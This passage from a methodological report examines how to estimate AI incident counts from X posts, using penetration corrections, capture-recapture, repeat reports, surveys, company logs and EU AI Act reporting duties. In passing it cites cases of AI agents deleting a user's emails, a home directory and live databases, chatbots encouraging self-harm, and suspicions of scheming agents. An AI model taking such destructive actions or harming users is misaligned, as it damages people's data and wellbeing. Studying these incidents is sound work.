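In these outbreaks, the number of posts per case rose and fell within weeks or months, far too quickly for changes in penetration to explain. Dividing each week's tweets by the share of Dutch people on Twitter would have changed the curve's height but not its shape.

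Hurricanes allow a comparison of online attention between places. Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues measured how often English-language tweets mentioned each Atlantic hurricane over about ten years in *Hurricanes and hashtags*. A storm in the strongest category got 4.6 times as much attention, on average, as one in the weakest category that caused the same deaths and damage. Maria devastated Puerto Rico in 2017 and was the deadliest storm of the decade, but use of its hashtag peaked at about a tenth of the level for Harvey and Irma, which struck the mainland United States that year.

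Differences in language and in the number of people affected explain part of the gap. Harvey and Irma each affected about 19 million people and Maria about 4 million, so the gap was only about twofold per person affected. Many Puerto Ricans tweet in Spanish, and in Spanish tweets Maria got about as much attention as Harvey, though less than Irma. But Maria also put 95% of Puerto Rico's mobile-phone masts out of action, which kept the people who most needed help from tweeting. Arnold and colleagues had no location for most of the tweets and couldn't separate victims from onlookers.

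AI incidents can also prevent their victims from posting. If an automated moderation system wrongly suspends someone's X account, the victim was on the platform, so coverage is 100%, but he can't post about the suspension there. The correction would still assign him an ordinary user's chance of posting.

All these studies selected posts by keyword, so they counted people commenting from a distance as well as people who were affected. The X study keeps only posts with a transcript or screenshot of an AI system misbehaving. This removes most commentary, so its count should depend less on news coverage, though coverage will still affect it. In the six weeks of the Ebola study, Americans searched Google for "Do I have Ebola" about 22,200 times. News coverage can evidently make people suspect that a rare problem affects them, and a user who has just read about a scheming AI agent may suspect that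 her own agent's odd behaviour is scheming too.

### Two incidents scaled up to 200

Small numbers would make the correction useless for many countries even if it had no bias, with a survey measuring coverage properly, every affected user posting and the monitor missing nothing.

If coverage is 1% and the monitor records two incidents, the estimate is 2 ÷ 0.01, or 200. But two records are consistent with an average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, so the 95% interval for the true number runs from about 24 to 720, a thirtyfold range. With a more realistic posting probability of 10%, the estimate would be 2,000 and the interval 240 to 7,200.

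The correction works worse for countries with no records, because it estimates zero incidents whatever the penetration. But if coverage is 0.5% and 600 incidents happen, the expected number of records is three, and the chance of getting none is e^−3, or 5%. At that coverage, having no records is therefore compatible with up to about 600 incidents.

Mobility researchers rarely have this problem because travel is common. Hawelka and colleagues left out countries with fewer than 10,000 resident Twitter users. About 8% of their users went abroad during the year, so a country just above that limit would typically have about 800 travellers. The X study found between one and two incidents per million X accounts in five months. At that rate, 10,000 accounts would produce about 0.015 incidents, and a country would need 6 to 8 million accounts to produce ten, which is at least five times as many as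 X has in Central Asia and Middle Africa combined.

Adding the countries together doesn't solve the problem, because the countries with the worst data get the largest weights. Suppose one country has 400 records at 40% coverage and another has two records at 1%. The estimates are 1,000 and 200, with standard errors of about 50 and 140. The two records add nearly three times as much uncertainty to the combined total as the 400 do.

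The weights also multiply mistakes. A fake screenshot from the first country adds 2.5 incidents to the estimate, while one from the second adds 100. Someone could make a product look dangerous in a particular country with a handful of fake posts.

### Nothing to calibrate against

The mobility researchers could rescue their estimates for Sweden with a multiplier based on New Zealand's migration records.

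AI has nothing comparable, with the partial exception of California's compulsory collision reports for self-driving cars. The share of those collisions that reaches X would be a poor guide to other AI incidents, because passers-by can film a robotaxi blocking a junction but not a hiring program rejecting an applicant. Migration is one kind of event, so a multiplier from New Zealand has some chance of working in Sweden. AI incidents would need a separate multiplier for each kind of harm, and for most kinds nobody has a complete count in even one country.

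Sometimes even the number of people exposed is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify trends in deepfake scams because attackers don't disclose how many people they target. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by using the whole population at risk as the denominator instead of the number of people criminals called, an approach they describe as rather weak.

### Faults that need only one post

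None of this is fatal to passive monitoring if the aim is to discover that a fault exists, because one good post can be enough. Suppose a widely used AI model has a fault that occurs 50,000 times around the world, and each occurrence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a post that the monitor finds. The chance of at least one such post is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99%

This holds even if coverage is extremely uneven. If 40,000 of the occurrences are in countries where nobody posts in a language the monitor can read, and the other 10,000 are in well-covered countries where each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a post, the expected number of posts is still five and the chance of detection is still 99%. A regulator in Chad can learn about the fault from a post in Canada and check whether the same model does the same thing in Chad.

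Now take a system that only one poorly covered country uses, such as software that decides who gets a farm subsidy. It fails 500 times, and each failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a post that the monitor finds:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^500 ≈ 0.5%

The monitor will almost certainly miss a fault that causes only 500 failures. Better coverage alone wouldn't help much. If each failure had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being detected as in the worldwide model, the probability of detecting the fault would rise to only about 5%, because 500 failures give few people the opportunity to post. At 1 in 100,000, the software would have to fail about 69,000 times for an even chance of discovery.

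A model that people use worldwide can also have local faults. A chatbot might give sound medical advice in English but dangerous advice in Amharic, and English-speaking users would not reveal the problem, however many there were. If the subsidy office never tells farmers that software made the decision, even 69,000 failures may produce no post that mentions AI.

Passive monitoring is therefore best at finding faults in the products of large international AI companies and worst at finding faults in systems that a single government or employer has bought. Penetration weights can't change this, because they multiply the number of incidents that a monitor has found, which here is zero.

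### What the counts can still support

Comparing one country with itself over time is the safest use. If coverage, posting probability and detection probability all stay the same, they cancel:

records in year 2 ÷ records in year 1 = incidents in year 2 ÷ incidents in year 1 (on average)

Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same principle when they argue that trends are more robust than totals, provided that the measurement method is fixed. Trends don't need a correction for penetration. If penetration is constant, it cancels with everything else, and if it changes, dividing by it may distort the trend. X's advertising reach fell by 22.3% in the year to October 2026, so dividing by reach would raise the later estimate by 29% relative to the earlier one. That would be right only if the people who left were as likely as those who stayed to have AI incidents and post about them. If they were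 mostly casual users who never used a coding agent, the 29% rise would be false.

Researchers have to check that coverage is stable, because it can change even within a year. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. Three of the twelve were safety tests and three summarised a general problem, which leaves six individual cases and a threefold rise. Mengesha and colleagues calculated from OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use that harmful conversations rose only 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject tripled from 4 million to 12 million. On those figures, the risk per conversation would have fallen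 by more than 40%.

The estimate depends heavily on one company's data, and the researchers give only a 59% probability that risk per conversation fell while exposure grew. The database also records mostly deaths and injuries, which could have risen faster than bad replies. Even so, someone with only the database entries might easily have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

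A count can also set limits on the true number. If the posts are genuine and the monitor has merged duplicates properly, there were at least as many incidents as it recorded. An upper limit requires an assumption about the smallest plausible chance that an incident is recorded. Suppose a researcher is confident that the monitor would record at least 1% of the cases in which a coding agent destroys an American company's live database. If it records none in a year, there were probably fewer than 300 cases, since 300 would produce at least three records on average. For rejected job applicants, the smallest plausible chance is close to zero, so the upper limit would be extremely high and the researcher should not give one.

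Penetration figures are most useful for deciding where to look next. Suppose well-covered countries have four records per million AI users, and a country with low penetration and 50 million AI users has three records in total. At the well-covered countries' rate, it would have 200. That gap is a good reason to pay someone who speaks the language to spend a few weeks searching local newspapers, court records and the platforms that people there do use. An editor of the AI Incident Database has already done something similar for Kosovo. The gap doesn't show that 197 incidents are missing, because people there may use AI differently.

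## Estimating how many incidents go unposted

To estimate how many incidents are missing from a country's records, researchers need to know how often the people affected there post about them. Platform penetration doesn't measure this, but a few methods might estimate it, at least for some kinds of harm. One clever method comes from a study of damaged street trees in New York.

### Repeat reports of one problem

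New Yorkers can report a hanging branch or a dead tree to the city. If few reports come from Queens, the trees there may be healthy or the residents may be slow to report problems, and the number of reported trees doesn't show which. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to separate the two explanations. The first report of a branch shows that it exists, so any later reports show how readily people in that area report a real problem.

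If reports arrive at random at a steady rate λ, then

λ = repeat reports ÷ total time in which repeats could arrive

and the average wait for a first report is 1 ÷ λ. The clock starts at the first report, because nobody knows when the branch broke. It stops when the city inspects or repairs the tree, or after 100 days at most.

Suppose that residents of two neighbourhoods each report 100 branches, and that the clock runs for 500 days in total in each. The first neighbourhood sends 100 repeats, so λ is 0.2 a day and the average wait is 5 days. The second sends 25, so λ is 0.05 and the wait is 20 days. If an unreported branch lies there for 20 days before someone drags it away, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−20λ), which is 2% in the first neighbourhood and 37% in the second. The same 100 reported branches therefore imply about 102 branches in one place and 158 in the other. (This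 last step needs an estimate of how long branches last, which the duplicates don't provide.)

The real data covered 223,416 requests over three years, and the researchers removed repeats by the same caller. They estimated that it took 2.2 days for someone to first report a hazardous tree in poor condition in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to sewers and pavements, it took 111 and 221 days. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others, and areas with higher incomes and more graduates tended to be faster. The researchers could not have found this from raw counts, since the areas that reported fastest had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems per tree.

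Liu and colleagues explain that the reports must be independent, so the method suits public problems that many strangers walk past but doesn't easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat. Someone must also log duplicate reports instead of discarding them. Even reports about street trees didn't quite fit the simple model, and the researchers had to allow for about two-thirds of incidents attracting no duplicates, however quickly people in the neighbourhood report problems.

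The X study has far fewer duplicates. Its 895 posts and 698 incidents leave at most 197 repeats. If every post were an independent report, and every incident attracted μ posts on average, then the average for incidents with at least one post would be

μ ÷ (1 − e^−μ) = 895 ÷ 698 = 1.28

This gives a μ of about 0.52, which means that 59% of incidents get no post and the true total is about 1,700. But 111 of the repeats concern the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Yue was the only witness, so everybody else was passing on her story. Another ten concern Claude's deletion of a home directory. The estimate changes a great deal when these are set aside:

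| Posts included | Repeats | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All 895 | 197 | 1,700 |
| Without the emails case | 86 | 3,300 |
| Without the emails and home directory cases | 76 | 3,700 |
| If the other repeats are also retellings | 0 | No upper limit |

Collecting more posts wouldn't help estimate how many incidents go unposted. When an agent deletes somebody's files, there is usually only one witness, so nobody else can report it independently. The number of repeat posts about an incident therefore measures how widely the first post spread.

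The method could still work for failures that many strangers encounter, such as a robotaxi blocking a junction. Researchers would have to keep only first-hand posts, each with its own photograph or video, and be suspicious of any written after the story had spread. The method might also work for a fault that makes a chatbot give thousands of people the same wrong answer until the company fixes it. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar use for software bug reports. But for a chatbot fault, λ depends on both how many people meet the fault and how readily they post. Researchers could show that faults in Polish go unnoticed for longer than faults in English, but not how many Polish speakers were harmed.

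### Overlap between two sources

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch carries marks. This is called capture-recapture, and two lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

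Suppose a search finds 300 incidents on X and 200 on Reddit, with 20 in both. The X search found 20 of the 200 Reddit incidents, or 10%. If it also found 10% of all incidents, the total is 300 ÷ 0.10, or 3,000. The two searches found 480 different incidents between them, so about 2,500 are missing from both. Because the overlap is only 20, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 1,800 to 4,000, even counting only chance error.

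The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Viral stories break this assumption. Adding 20 famous incidents that appear on both platforms lowers the estimate from 3,000 to 320 × 220 ÷ 40, or 1,760, even though there are now 20 more incidents. Researchers can set the famous cases aside, estimate the rest, and then add the famous ones back. Cases with striking screenshots are also more likely than dull ones to reach both platforms, and this milder bias is harder to remove.

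The error can go the other way if people who have complained on X don't repeat the complaint on Reddit. That makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. My guess, which isn't based on data, is that shared publicity matters more for AI incidents, so most estimates of this kind are probably too low.

Matching also has to be accurate. If the researchers in the example recognise only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, the estimate doubles to 6,000. If they recognise all 20 but wrongly match 20 more, the estimate halves to 1,500. AI incidents are unusually hard to match because one system can fail many people in nearly the same way. Paeth and colleagues describe reports of self-driving car accidents with no technical details to distinguish one from another. Matching would be harder still with the X study's data, because the researchers removed usernames for privacy, and those might have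 linked a post on X to the same person's post on Reddit.

A search found no study that applies capture-recapture to AI incident databases. The closest study, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), estimates how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log that should have recorded them. In a live test in which logging software actually lost records, the method usually gave a range that contained the true number. It failed when the logs tended to lose the same actions, or when records had to be matched by what the agent did instead of by an exact identifier, and its output did not show that it had failed. The estimate was also unreliable with two logs of a similar kind, and became reliable only with a separate record of what the agents had changed. By analogy, X and court records might make a better pair than X and Reddit.

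The existing databases would make a poor pair for this estimate. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew on three of them for incidents involving children. After excluding duplicates, it had 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A count of those duplicates would be a starting point for an estimate, but all three databases rely on English-language news, so they are likely to share the most widely reported stories and may all miss one that appears only in a Tamil newspaper.

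The counts also become very small once researchers remove duplicates. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries about American chatbot users and self-harm in the OECD's monitor. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had six. If all three of the OECD's cases were among those six, the formula would give a total of 6. If only one was, it would give 18, and if none was, it would give no estimate.

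The formula also leaves out incidents that had no chance of being posted. If faulty software secretly rejects 5,000 job applicants, none of these rejections will appear on X or Reddit, and the estimate in the example will still be 3,000.

This would be less of a problem if one of the lists were a fair sample of all incidents. The formula would then work even if X covered programmers well and pensioners hardly at all, because the fair sample would include each group's incidents in the right proportion. Surveying people at random is the obvious way to get such a sample.

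### Asking a representative sample

Researchers could ask a random sample of adults whether an AI system had harmed them in the past year, whether they use X, and whether they posted about the harm there. The answers would give direct estimates of h, s and q. An invented survey of 10,000 adults shows how this might look:

| | Number | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed by AI in the past year (h) | 200 of 10,000 | 2% | 1.7–2.3% |
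| Of these, use X (s) | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24–37% |
| Of these, posted about it on X (q) | 6 of 60 | 10% | 4–21% |

(To keep things simple, every adult counts as exposed, and nobody suffers more than one incident.)

In a country with 50 million adults, this would mean a million incidents, of which about 30,000 were posted on X and 970,000 were not. If a monitor had recorded 300 of the incidents posted on X, its detection probability d would be about 1%. No other method in this section estimates the number of incidents, the share posted, and the detection probability together.

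The estimate of q is the least precise. Six people posted, and the interval around 10% puts the number of posted incidents anywhere from about 11,000 to 62,000. To estimate q to within two percentage points, the researchers would need about 1,000 affected X users, which would mean surveying about 167,000 randomly chosen adults. Adding a few questions to existing large surveys would be much cheaper than starting a new one.

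Surveys also tend to exaggerate rare harms. Suppose AI harmed 0.1% of people, but 1% of the others wrongly report harm because they misread the question or blame AI for an ordinary computer fault. A survey of 10,000 people would find 10 real cases and about 100 false ones. Follow-up questions about what happened, when, and which system was involved should remove many of the false cases. A survey of the general public is unsuitable for incidents as rare as an agent wiping a company's live database, and a survey of software firms would work better.

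Surveys will undercount harms that people don't recognise. A mother who doesn't know that an algorithm flagged her family will answer no if asked whether AI has harmed them. Researchers can partly get around this by asking about the outcome, such as whether an authority stopped her benefits, and then asking the authority which decisions involved software. They would need the mother's consent and the authority's cooperation. Some victims will also be too ashamed to tell an interviewer about a romance scam, though an anonymous form should get more honest answers than a public platform.

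Surveys are by far the best way to find missing incidents in countries with low coverage, because interviewers can telephone or visit people who have never used X, in whatever language they speak. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend surveys for harms that are too private or diffuse for individual reports, and for harms that have become common enough to show up in the general population, such as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

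A brief search found no survey with figures for AI harm by country, though one may exist. YouGov's *Public adoption sentiment feelings and regulatory demands on AI* compares AI use across countries. It found that 33% of people in the Netherlands use AI for work at least once a week, compared with 29% in Spain, 28% in Canada and 27% in both the United States and Romania. These figures, which differ little among the five countries, help estimate U, the number of people exposed, but they don't measure h. Mittal and colleagues asked about bad experiences, but they surveyed only experienced users of AI agents, so their results can't be used to estimate a rate for any country.

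### Usage data from companies

Companies can measure some harms in their own logs, including ones that users would never post about. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often its models gave undesirable replies in challenging conversations of this kind.

Mengesha and colleagues used these figures to estimate that the risk per conversation fell between 2024 and 2025. They began with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% who are American, and scaled up to cover other companies' chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the 0.15% to every month, and assumed that undesirable replies made up 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

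The same inputs give a weekly figure for the start and end of the period:

January 2024: 34 million × 0.15% × 60% ≈ 31,000 bad conversations a week

December 2025: 243 million × 0.15% × 8% ≈ 29,000 bad conversations a week

The number was about the same at the end as at the start, although seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. The yearly total still rose, because the better models arrived only in August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period.

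The level is much less certain than the trend. OpenAI measured undesirable replies in conversations it considered challenging, and a model probably does better in easier ones, so 31,000 and 29,000 may both be too high. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for companion apps, which many teenagers use and which are designed to be agreeable.

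Even so, a few published percentages made it possible to estimate the scale of a harm that appeared only a handful of times in the news databases. Similar figures for other countries and other harms would help a great deal. For coding agents, the most useful figure would be the share of tasks in each country in which the agent deleted something and the user immediately tried to restore it.

However, a company can see only what happens inside its product. OpenAI may know that a model gave someone bad advice, but not whether the person followed it. It has no logs of a cloned voice made with free software on a scammer's own computer. A company that publishes honest figures may also look worse than one that publishes nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible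 in its data, so its counts can't be used to estimate how common failures are or how risky each company is.

### Compulsory reports

A law that requires companies to report incidents could provide a record independent of social-media posts, as California's collision reports already do for self-driving cars. If a regulator received 80 reports of a certain kind of incident and a monitor of X had found four of them, the monitor's overall chance of recording such an incident, s × q × d, would be about 5%. Researchers could then multiply the monitor's count by 20 to estimate the total, although with only four matches the right multiplier could be anywhere from 8 to 70. The estimate would probably still be too low for minor incidents, because serious ones attract more posts.

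The European Union's AI Act has the widest reporting rules, but much of this duty is not yet in force in practice:

| Who must report serious incidents | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and public benefits | Mostly national authorities | Probably 2 December 2027 |
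| The same, for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mostly national authorities | Probably 2 August 2028 |

The later dates come from amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). Without the amendments, the rules for the listed areas would have applied from 2 August 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* gives both new dates.

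The postponed dates probably apply to incident reporting, but the Act's structure leaves this uncertain. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. The duty to report is in Article 73, in a different chapter, so its date may not have changed. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are postponed, and until they apply, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover.

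The delay affects the incidents that posts are worst at revealing, such as wrongful decisions by hiring or benefits software. Once the rules apply, the companies and authorities that run such software will have to report serious incidents whether or not the victims know about them.

The incident-reporting duty for general-purpose models has already had some effect. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

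The amendments also centralize more of the supervision. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office becomes the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. It will also receive some of the serious-incident reports. This should reduce the risk that authorities in 27 countries each see a few cases of the same fault and none notices the pattern.

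Researchers may not benefit, because nothing requires the authorities to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports will go to different parts of the EU system, with no mandate to combine them or share them with the public. They also think the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The Californian and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. Even a yearly table of report counts by country and type of system, without names, would be enough to check a monitor's totals. To calculate the share of incidents the monitor found, researchers would also need the dates and a short description of each case.

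### How the methods compare

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Likely error in the number of incidents | Low-coverage populations it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat reports | How quickly people report a problem | Several independent witnesses and a log of duplicates | Too low if repeats retell a famous post | Few, because it needs posts from them |
| Capture-recapture | Incidents missing from both lists | Two unrelated lists and accurate matching | Usually too low, but too high if matches are missed | Those that at least one list samples fairly |
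| Surveys | h, s and q | A large random sample and careful follow-up questions | Too high for rare harms, too low for harms people don't recognise | Most adults, including people who are offline |
| Company usage data | Exposure, and harms visible in logs | Published figures by country and type of use | Too low for harm that happens outside the product | Users of large companies' products in any country |
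| Compulsory reports | Serious incidents, and the share that posts miss | A law, compliance and public data | Too low, because companies miss or withhold cases | People without accounts, where such a law applies |
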